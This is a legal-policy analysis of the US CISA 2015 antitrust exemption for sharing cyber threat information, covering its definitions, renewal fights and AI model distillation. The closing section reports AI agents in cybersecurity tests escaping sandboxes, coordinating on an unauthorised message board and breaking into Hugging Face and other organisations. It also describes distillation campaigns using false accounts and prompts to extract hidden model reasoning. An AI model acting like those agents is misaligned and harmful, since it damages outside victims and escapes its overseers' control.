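Phishing is sending a deceptive message to trick someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Suppose attackers email the staff of a hotel chain, pretending to be its computer help desk. A clerk follows a link in the email and types her password into a false login page. That night the attackers log in as the clerk and install a program that takes orders from an outside server. They copy a folder containing guest records and a draft of next summer's room rates. The chain discovers the breach a week later, and the head of security at a rival chain asks what happened.

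| What the victim could tell the rival | How the definitions treat it | Does the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The address that had been probing its login page beforehand | Malicious reconnaissance | Yes |
| The email's sender, subject, text and link | A method of tricking a legitimate user | Yes |
| The names of the staff who received the email | Rarely necessary | Usually not, though "accounts staff" would be fine |
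| The fact that the login page asked only for a password | A vulnerability | Yes |
| How the attackers used the password to get in | A method of defeating a security control | Yes |
| The time at which they logged in | Another attribute of the threat | Yes |
| The address of the outside server | Malicious command and control | Yes |
| The fact that they copied guest records and a file of rates | Harm from an incident | Yes |
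| The guest records and the rates themselves | Not necessary to describe the harm | No |
| The cost of repairing its systems | Harm from an incident | Probably |
| A filter that blocks the email | A defensive measure | Yes |
| A program that breaks into the attackers' server to delete the files | Not a defensive measure | No |

If the answer is no, ordinary law applies. Sending a rival next summer's rates would risk violating antitrust law. Naming the clerk would raise privacy concerns but would probably not harm competition.

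Suppose the victim adds that 400 guests cancelled their bookings when the news came out. The cancellations are a harm from the incident, and the departments accept "damage or loss" as something companies may describe. The word "necessary" is a weak limit, because information about a loss is nearly always necessary to describe that loss. The prohibited-conduct clause may not apply either, because past cancellations aren't a price, a cost, a customer list or a future plan. The best argument against protection is about purpose, since the rival's security team can't use the figure to protect a computer but its sales department would like to have it.

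### How narrow the definitions are

The Senate committee called the definition of an indicator narrow and its contents "an exhaustive list". The strongest evidence that the definition is narrow is how the definitions of the terms it uses fit together. A vulnerability is a weakness in a security control, a control is a protection against an unauthorised effort, and a threat is an action that may lead to one. In each case, the effort must be against an information system or the information in it. A manufacturer that discovers a fault in its brakes, however deadly, can't use the exemption to discuss it with competitors unless the fault would help somebody interfere with a computer.

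The catch-all for "any other attribute" of a threat is hard to reconcile with an exhaustive list. However, it covers only attributes of a cybersecurity threat, so companies can use it to share more details of an attack but not to share information about other kinds of danger.

The catch-all also requires that no other law prohibit the disclosure, a condition the other kinds of indicator don't have. Elsewhere, CISA 2015 overrides laws that conflict with sharing. A plaintiff could argue that an attribute is not an indicator if antitrust law would forbid exchanging it, so the exemption doesn't apply. The exemption would then fail for these attributes whenever a company needed it. A court would probably disagree, because antitrust law forbids agreements that harm competition and doesn't prohibit disclosing particular facts about attackers. A careful lawyer would still try to fit the information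 under another heading.

The words "process, or procedure" in the definition of a vulnerability widen what companies can share, because almost any way of organising work can weaken a security control. A bank might have too few people on its night shift, or rely on a contractor that doesn't vet its staff. Two banks could discuss these weaknesses as vulnerabilities, and each would learn something about the other's staffing and suppliers. The word "necessary" and the purpose of the exchange again limit what they can share. One bank may need to know that attackers deceived the other's night staff, but it doesn't need to know what those staff earn.

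The statute also gains some breadth by leaving "assistance" undefined. The committees' joint statement supports reading the term as work, since it refers to companies "assisting with the prevention, investigation, or mitigation of a cybersecurity threat", but the statement doesn't limit the kind of work. Assistance has to concern a threat, whereas companies may share indicators and measures that concern only a vulnerability. The difference is probably small, because a threat need only be something that "may" lead to an attack.

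The committee was therefore right that the exemption covers a narrow subject, but it was too confident about how much detail companies could share on that subject.

### The privacy dispute of 2015

The strongest objections to the definitions in 2015 came from people worried about privacy. The terms that limit the antitrust exemption also determine when a company may monitor activity on its network and pass information to the government. Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, argued in a Senate speech, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Bill* (Franken, 2015), that the definitions would let companies use these powers when there was no real threat. He proposed an amendment, which more than 30 civil society groups supported.

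He wanted to define a threat as an action "reasonably likely" to result in an unauthorised effort, rather than one that "may" result in one. He also wanted to remove "potential" harm from the list of indicators, because companies could share a vast range of personal communications as evidence of harm that had not happened. Finally, he objected that the catch-all depended on whether the law allowed disclosure of a threat's attribute. Privacy law protects information about people, he pointed out, so the test should be whether a company could lawfully share the information itself.

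Franken noted that the Department of Homeland Security, which would receive much of the information, had called the definition of an indicator "expansive". He thought the breadth would harm security as well as privacy, because analysts would have to find the useful warnings among many irrelevant ones. Richard Durbin, who co-sponsored the amendment, told the Senate that Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon could not support the bill as it stood.

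The main reply from business came from a coalition of trade associations, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CISA amendments should strengthen the bill* (2015). The coalition argued that changing "may" and removing "potential" would lead to long court cases about what the terms meant, when the bill was meant to give companies certainty. It said that indicators rarely if ever contain personal information. It also argued that the bill could not be a surveillance measure, because its sponsors had revised it to limit sharing to cybersecurity purposes and to stop the government from using indicators to investigate serious violent felonies.

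The leaders of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, made a similar argument on the Senate floor. Feinstein said that Franken's amendment, like two others, would replace clear requirements with a subjective standard and make companies fear liability. Burr stressed that sharing was voluntary, so companies that disliked the bill could stay out.

Burr's point addressed the technology companies' concerns better than those of their customers, who would have no say in whether a company shared information about them. The coalition's argument about certainty was stronger, because a security team under attack would find it much easier to decide whether an action "may" lead to harm than to estimate how likely the harm was. But "may" is easy to apply largely because it rules out so little, which was Franken's complaint.

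The Senate rejected Franken's amendment on 27 October 2015, one of four that failed that morning (SC Media, *Four of five CISA amendments struck down during morning Senate session*). Congress passed the final act in December as part of a $1.1 trillion spending bill. The White House supported it, but privacy activists still objected (*Congress passes long-stalled cybersecurity bill*, 2015). Section 650 still contains all three phrases that Franken tried to change.

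## The statute in use: participation, lapses and renewal

Congress wanted CISA 2015 to make companies share more threat information, but after eleven years there is little evidence on whether it did. The best figures cover a single channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the cybersecurity agency launched in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that an organisation signs an agreement and sets up a server that exchanges indicators with the government's server. The organisation connects this server to its own security equipment, so a warning about a malicious website can reach its defences within moments.

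### Participation in the federal programme

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the department's internal watchdog, has reviewed the programme several times. The figures below come from its latest review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), where "CISA" means the agency, not the act.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
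|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2024 the programme lost 65 per cent of its participants. The volume of sharing fell by 93 per cent in two years, then rose almost tenfold in one year.

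A single participant accounted for most of each swing. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped in 2022. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the reason was unspecified security concerns about moving information from the agency's own system into AIS. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and added more than 4 million items each to the collection for federal agencies and the one open to all participants. Without the platform, the total for 2024 would have been below 2.3 million. The total may count some items twice, if the platform put the same ones in both collections.

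Participation and the volume of information shared both grew in 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG (2022) found that the agency had made limited progress over those two years in improving the quality of what it shared. For the latest review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views. The ten that replied, all private organisations, found AIS useful, but the other 125 may have disagreed.

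The inspector general criticised the agency for doing too little to recruit participants. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a joint report by several inspectors general found other barriers. Some agencies were reluctant to pass on what companies had told them, classified information was hard to move into unclassified systems, and AIS sent everyone the same feed.

None of these problems has much to do with antitrust law, but that doesn't show whether the exemption works. Companies would have no antitrust worries to report if the exemption had removed them, or if antitrust had never held them back. The exemption also stayed the same from 2016 to 2024, so it can't explain why participation nearly tripled and then collapsed.

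AIS is a poor guide to the exemption's effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, it mainly distributes indicators that government agencies provide, whereas the exemption covers what companies share with each other. Companies can do that by email, by telephone or through an industry's sharing centre, and there seems to be no count of such exchanges, either now or from before 2015. The department was also building AIS under other legal powers before Congress passed the act, so it is not clear that the programme exists because of the act.

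The official reviews have been more informative about privacy, the main concern of the act's opponents in 2015. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act. But the reviews examined how the government handled information, not what companies send each other.

People who advise companies make larger claims for the act. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that organisations had increased their sharing over the decade, often relying on the act's protections. The firm's main example is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Wiley credits the act with enabling a stronger response, and quotes a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) official who praised the industry for inviting the bureau's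 technical teams in. This cooperation between companies and the government may show the value of the act's immunity from suit, but it is weak evidence for the antitrust exemption, because letting the FBI into a network raises few antitrust concerns.

### The two lapses

Congress gave the act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025 without a renewal. A government shutdown began the next day, and the deal that ended it on 12 November revived the act until 30 January 2026. The act lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February, when President Trump signed a spending law that extended it to 30 September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) takes the dates of both gaps from the cybersecurity agency's guidance.

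Sharing remained legal during the gaps, but new sharing no longer had the act's protections. A company that warned a rival in October 2025 had to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 policy statement. Wiley notes that the February law applied retroactively from the original expiry, so that company should have ended up protected, though it couldn't have known this when it sent the warning.

Before the act expired, and again in 2026, industry groups predicted that companies would disclose fewer threats if it lapsed. Federal officials said a lapse would disrupt real-time intelligence sharing, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the act's explicit authorisations, the market for cybersecurity services between companies "may collapse".

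Reports after the lapse were much milder. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the first lapse had only a limited effect on data sharing. It also quoted executives of two security firms who welcomed the new extension. Halcyon's executive said the lapse had shown the need for a long-term solution. Mimecast's chief executive called it "brief but concerning" and said that organisations without legal protection operate in isolation. Neither gave an example of a withheld warning.

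Michael Daniel was in a better position to notice a change because he leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations that were new to sharing or might have shared more. Daniel wants Congress to renew the act, so his first remark is more convincing than it would be from an opponent. But he was speaking about a whole year, and the act was in force for most of it.

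The lapses are weak evidence in either direction. Six weeks is a short time, and companies with established arrangements could reasonably expect Congress to restore a law with support in both parties. Some may have kept sharing without asking a lawyer. The immunity from suit and the protection from public records requests lapsed along with the antitrust exemption, so even a sharp fall in sharing would not have shown which protection mattered. Daniel's account shows at most that companies already used to sharing didn't stop as soon as their protection ended. He thought the uncertainty might still deter companies that had never shared before.

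### GOLD EAGLE

In July 2026 the Trump administration gave Congress a new reason to renew the act. AI models can now search software for flaws on what officials call an unprecedented scale, so several organisations may waste effort finding, checking and repairing the same flaw. An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work, and the White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). The Treasury houses it, with support from the Department of War, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency.

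Companies and maintainers of open-source software report flaws to the clearinghouse, which checks that each flaw is real and that nobody else is already working on it. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on repairs (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The reports pass through VINCE, a platform that the cybersecurity agency already used to coordinate work on vulnerabilities (GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). At the launch, officials were still building a way to share information about the flaws without leaking it to attackers, who could exploit any that had not been repaired.

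A senior White House official told reporters that CISA 2015 made GOLD EAGLE possible and that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Federal News Network reported that industry associations repeated the point in a July letter to House leaders. The act applies fairly directly to GOLD EAGLE, because a report of a software flaw is a cyber threat indicator and a patch is a defensive measure. A bank that reports a flaw to the clearinghouse mainly needs the act's immunity from suit and its protection from public records requests. The antitrust exemption matters most when engineers from competing firms work on the same repair.

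The official was probably right about companies' willingness to take part, but less clearly right about the clearinghouse itself. GOLD EAGLE rests on an executive order, which would remain in force if the act expired. But participation is voluntary, as the law firm K&L Gates (2026) points out, so a company that lost its legal protection could stop reporting. This has not been tested, because the act has not lapsed since GOLD EAGLE launched.

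Some companies may hesitate even while the act is in force. American Banker reported that one expert, Gesser, advised banks to find out in writing, before joining, who can see findings that identify them, whether regulators can use those findings in investigations, and whether the sharing qualifies for the act's liability protections.

### The dispute over a long renewal

The long renewal has support in both parties and both chambers. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call he would support a long-term renewal if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection comes from anger at the cybersecurity agency's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, not from concerns about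 antitrust or threat information. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the act with the agency.

The accusation is fair about the antitrust exemption, which two companies can use without dealing with any agency. But Paul can use the renewal to try to get his amendment passed even if he doesn't believe the act itself threatens free speech. Other senators want the renewal, and as chairman he can hold up the bill until they agree to the amendment. In 2025 he cancelled a committee session at which Peters expected the renewal to come up.

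Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the act through fiscal year 2035. One would change nothing else, while the other would also rename the act and apply its protections retroactively to the first lapse. In the House, the Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, that would extend the act to 2035 with some changes, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026.

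Supporters have therefore turned to the annual defence bill, which goes through the Armed Services committees rather than Paul's. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. Section 1706 would extend the act through 2035, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that it would also define AI and critical infrastructure and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The government would have to remain able to share indicators in real time and to give companies technical help if they wanted it. Section 1706 is separate from the attempt to add an antitrust exemption for AI developers to the same bill. Defining AI would not itself widen the act's existing exemption, because companies would still need to show that they were sharing an indicator, a defensive measure or assistance.

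On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the leaders of the Armed Services committees to keep section 1706 in the final bill. The signatories included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Bankers Association and the Edison Electric Institute, which suggests that many industries use the act or want to (Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*). They argued that AI systems find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders have very little time to warn each other, and that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". The point about AI is strong, but the claim about legal certainty is harder to reconcile with Daniel's account, because companies had gone a year with very little of it and he had seen little change.

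### The December deadline

A stopgap funding law moved the act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The House passed it by 370 votes to 48 (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*), and Trump signed it on 2 September. The act's renewal is therefore now tied to arguments about government spending. A motion to begin Senate debate on the chamber's own defence bill had failed on 14 July, with Democrats citing the war with Iran and the size of the budget.

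Congress had still not settled the matter by 4 December, a week before the deadline. The day before, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had begun the procedure for a vote on a package that would include another stopgap and possibly the defence bill (Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators had not published the package's text. If it included the defence bill with section 1706 intact, the act could run to 2035. If it included only a stopgap, the act would probably be extended by a few months, since the White House had suggested funding the government until 31 March (the law firm Akin (2026), in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*). If the two parties failed to agree, the act would lapse for a third time.

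Paul may not be able to block a renewal for much longer. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, so he will lose the committee chair in January. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his bill to extend the law unchanged for ten years.

A new majority would also have to decide whether to update the act for AI or only extend it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on 20 November that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. According to Bureaucracy Times's summary of the report, the office also thought AI-specific threats were difficult to report under a law written before generative AI. Daniel told Roll Call that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions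 cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that they would benefit from an update to cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model to copy its abilities. He favours renewing the act unchanged for a medium term while Congress writes the new definitions.

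## Security threats: sharing information about model distillation

Distillation is a difficult case for the 2015 definitions because someone can copy much of a model's ability without breaking into anything. They send the model questions, as any customer does, and keep the answers.

### What the developers disclosed

To distil a model, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The technique is common and usually harmless. Developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Google's cloud business offers distillation as a service. The dispute is about companies that break a rival's terms of service by using its model as the teacher. In a distillation campaign, they send the model huge numbers of prompts designed to draw out a particular skill, such as writing software, and spread the prompts over many accounts so that no single account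 looks unusual.

Three frontier developers described such campaigns within two weeks in February 2026. On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's main model. Gemini reasons in text before it answers, and users normally see only a summary of this reasoning. The prompts were designed to make it show the full reasoning, apparently so that someone could reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It didn't name the sender, but said it had seen similar attempts by companies and researchers around the world.

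On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee that studies competition with China. It accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen DeepSeek staff hide the source of their traffic behind other companies' routers and write code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but objected to anyone using its outputs to build imitation frontier models (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)).

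The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

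Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three developers bought it from proxy services, which resell access through networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

These are the companies' own accounts, and all three have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence behind its attributions, such as network addresses and data attached to the requests, but did not publish the evidence itself. It also used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported.

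### The easy case: stealing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. If intruders use a stolen password to enter a developer's network and copy the weights, that is a cybersecurity threat under the 2015 Act. The Act's definition covers unauthorised efforts to compromise the confidentiality of information on a computer system.

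The developer can therefore tell its rivals how the intruders got in and which server received the file. It can also say that they took model weights, because the U.S. Code's definition of a cyber threat indicator includes "a description of the information exfiltrated". It could not send the weights themselves or launch plans for an unreleased model.

Senator Adam Schiff's office is therefore too sweeping when it claims, in its summary of the Schiff–Banks bill, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, that current law protects the sharing of cyber threats but not of AI threats. The exemption applies in the same way whether a stolen file holds model weights or payroll records. The gap is in cases where nobody breaks in. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that thieves of advanced technology used to need an intrusion, but can now try to clone some of a model's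 abilities through "legitimate API access", the ordinary connection that lets customers' software use the model.

### Is distillation a cybersecurity threat?

Sending prompts to a model is clearly an action through an information system. Whether it meets the rest of the definition of a threat depends mainly on whether the effort is unauthorised and whether it harms something the definition protects, such as confidentiality.

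Developers have a good argument that the campaigns Anthropic described were unauthorised, because the customers lied about who they were to buy a service that Anthropic refuses to sell them. The argument is much weaker against a company that opens an account in its own name and later trains a model on the answers. That company had permission to send its prompts, and only broke a promise about how it would use the answers.

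It is harder to show that distillation threatens confidentiality, because the model sends each answer to the person who asked for it and the weights never leave the developer's computers. The most awkward evidence for the developers is in the same report, where Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that distillation attacks do not typically put average users at risk, because "they do not threaten the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services". Google was explaining who should worry, not interpreting CISA 2015, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it.

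A developer could reply that the model's ability, which is stored in the weights, is confidential, and that millions of answers let a rival reconstruct it. But the student model ends up with different weights, and companies are usually free to learn from how a competitor's product behaves. The reply works better for hidden reasoning. Google withholds the full text of Gemini's reasoning, so a prompt written to extract it is an attempt to obtain information that the system keeps confidential. Anthropic reported that Moonshot tried something similar late in its campaign. DeepSeek's method is less clearly an attack on confidentiality, because its prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

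The statute's wording gives developers two more arguments. First, Congress listed "security" separately from confidentiality and did not define it, so evading a developer's identity checks might itself harm the system's security. Second, the statute's indicators include malicious command and control, which covers unauthorised remote use of a system. A proxy network built on false accounts fits that description almost exactly, and the definition doesn't mention confidentiality. However, the exemption protects only sharing meant to help against a cybersecurity threat, so a company would still have to show that the distillation was one.

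The exclusion for consumer terms of service has limited effect here because the campaigns relied heavily on commercial access and resellers. An agreement to buy access for use in software is normally a business contract, so the exclusion doesn't apply, though a breach must still meet the main definition of a threat. Accounts under Anthropic's arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, which the company said distillers exploited most often, are harder to classify because the statute doesn't define "consumer". Even on a consumer account, using a false identity may make the conduct more than a breach of terms.

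The exemption probably covers information about prompts that try to extract hidden reasoning, especially prompts sent through false accounts. It may also cover information about mass querying for ordinary answers through false accounts, but this is less certain. It probably doesn't cover information about a customer who uses a genuine account and breaks only the rule against training on the outputs. A developer often can't tell these cases apart until it has exchanged information with others.

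### What one developer could usefully tell another

A proxy service can resell access to several companies' models, so each company sees only part of the service's traffic. Anthropic confirmed some of its attributions with partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank quoted by Just Security, has listed four kinds of information that developers could share to counter distillation. If distillation is a cybersecurity threat, each kind matches part of the definition of an indicator, but each also raises a difficulty.

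| Information | Example | Where it fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account indicators | A payment method that hundreds of accounts share | Another attribute of a threat | It may identify people or reveal customers |
| Network origins | The addresses a proxy service uses | Malicious command and control | Unrelated customers may use the same addresses |
| Behavioural patterns | Thousands of similar prompts about one skill, sent at coordinated times | Another attribute of a threat | It may show what a rival's users want or how its detection works |
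| Hashed prompts | A short code computed from the text of a prompt | Another attribute of a threat, or a signature | A small change of wording produces a different code |

Account indicators raise the most legal questions. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and a researcher's name may be directly related to the threat. The name of an innocent person who bought access from the same reseller is not directly related, so the company would have to remove it. The bar on exchanging customer lists also matters, because a list of every business that used a proxy service might be very useful to a rival's sales staff, although twenty false accounts from one campaign would be of little use to them.

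Distillers' behavioural patterns fit the catch-all for other attributes of a threat better than they fit malicious reconnaissance. Malicious reconnaissance includes unusual communications that seem intended to gather technical information, but that information must concern a threat or a vulnerability, and distillers are looking for good answers rather than weaknesses.

Hashing helps protect privacy and trade secrets, because two companies can find out that they received the same prompt without showing each other its text. But distillers can easily defeat a simple hash by varying the prompt. Anthropic described variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, and each variation would have its own hash. To match the variations, companies would have to share something closer to the text.

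Developers could also share the software they use to detect distillation, which would be a defensive measure if distillation is a threat. Google has a more aggressive defence that can degrade the student model's performance. A defensive measure must not substantially harm information on somebody else's system without consent, and that information would include a student model. Google could answer that it changes only its own model's output. It is less certain that the exemption covers this technique than that it covers a detector.

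### How much the developers have shared

Anthropic said in February that it was already sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The three founded the Forum, a nonprofit, with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, described the same news as an announcement by the companies and argued that the effort would need more explicit government oversight to go further (FDD, 2026).

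Two months later the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, gave a House subcommittee on cybersecurity a more cautious picture. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) said that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. In answer to a question, he said that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

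The Bloomberg report and the testimony are compatible, because companies can exchange some signs of a campaign while their lawyers restrict the conversation and rule out any joint response. Together, the two sources contradict Just Security's claim that American companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation. The cooperation is limited, and it began without any new exemption.

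Meserole also told the subcommittee that foreign models used to match American ones after 12 to 18 months and now do so after four to six. He thought the change was related to the growth of distillation, but did not estimate how much distillation had contributed.

### Why they have not shared more

Meserole blamed antitrust law, and he is well placed to know what the Forum's members discuss. He said he was not advocating particular policies, but he was speaking for companies that would benefit from clearer protection, and antitrust is an easier reason to give Congress than unwillingness to help a competitor. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often give the same reason in private, but concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

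The government has done little to reassure the lawyers. Ten days after the Bloomberg report, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, about the three companies working together. He declined to discuss their cooperation specifically and said that collaboration in AI was "something that we monitor" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

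Rivalry is a less obvious obstacle to sharing information about distillation than to other kinds of sharing. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an estimate by American authorities that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in revenue a year, which gives them a shared reason to stop it. Each still gains when a rival's model is copied instead of its own. The lost revenue also complicates the legal position, because a plaintiff could argue that the companies were protecting their sales rather than their computers.

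Trade secrets and privacy probably matter too. A developer that explains how it recognises distillers also shows a competitor how its monitoring works, and perhaps which skills its customers pay for. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, warned the Senate that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand AI risks. Companies have even stronger reasons to withhold such information from rivals. Prompts can also contain customers' confidential documents, and CISA 2015 overrides privacy law only for indicators and defensive measures. If distillation is not a threat under the Act, a company that shares prompts loses that protection along with the antitrust exemption.

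Meserole's distinction between identifying distillation and countering it is the best clue to which explanation matters most. Companies have cautiously compared notes on identifying distillers but avoided discussing a joint response, where the antitrust risk is greater. If secrecy and privacy were the main obstacles, companies would be most reluctant to compare notes on identification, because that reveals the most about their customers and monitoring. Their behavior suggests that they do fear antitrust liability, at least for joint responses. It doesn't show that they would share much more if Congress removed the risk, and under the U.S. Code, nothing in the act creates a duty to share.

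### Refusing service together

When one developer sends another a list of suspicious addresses, the recipient can block them, watch them or ignore them. If three developers instead agree to refuse service to every account on a common list, they give up their independent decisions about whom to sell to, which competition law is meant to protect. Lawyers call such an agreement a group boycott, and courts have treated some boycotts as per se violations. The exemption would not cover it, just as it would not cover an agreement to stop buying a supplier's flawed product.

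Distillation makes the risk worse because the companies suspected of it are often competitors, which could claim that the leading American developers had combined to keep them out of the market. The list might also include innocent companies, such as a small software company that had bought access through the wrong reseller. That company could lose all three models at once, with no comparable alternative, and would have a strong motive to sue.

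Developers can avoid most of the antitrust risk by deciding separately whether to close an account. Anthropic's terms already bar the conduct it described, and so do Google's, so neither needs the other's consent. Each can treat a rival's warning as a reason to investigate, then act on its own evidence and rules. If several companies cut off the same customer within days, a plaintiff may still allege a secret agreement, and a record of each company's own reasons would be the best defense. The Schiff–Banks bill would name distillation by certain foreign countries as a risk that companies may address together, but boycotts would stay illegal, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office.

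## Incidents: sharing information about AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. An agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs, as well as answer questions. CISA 2015 is about attacks on computers, but Congress presumably didn't imagine that the attacker might be a company's own product.

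### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the tests in sandboxes, environments meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents got out and guessed that Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish AI models and datasets, might hold answers to their test questions. They got into Hugging Face's internal systems using login details that some of its users had left exposed online.

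An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. Their investigation, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covered 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) post of the same title. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into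 the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and the two companies' announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or did what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace a security alert to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
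| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, blocks the known routes, and tells the software's maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
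| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' involvement |

On 20 July the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation, but it had not been able to identify the attacker alone, even after analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. The credentials and the server name are the kind of information Congress meant companies to share.

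### Other break-ins during tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results. In six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

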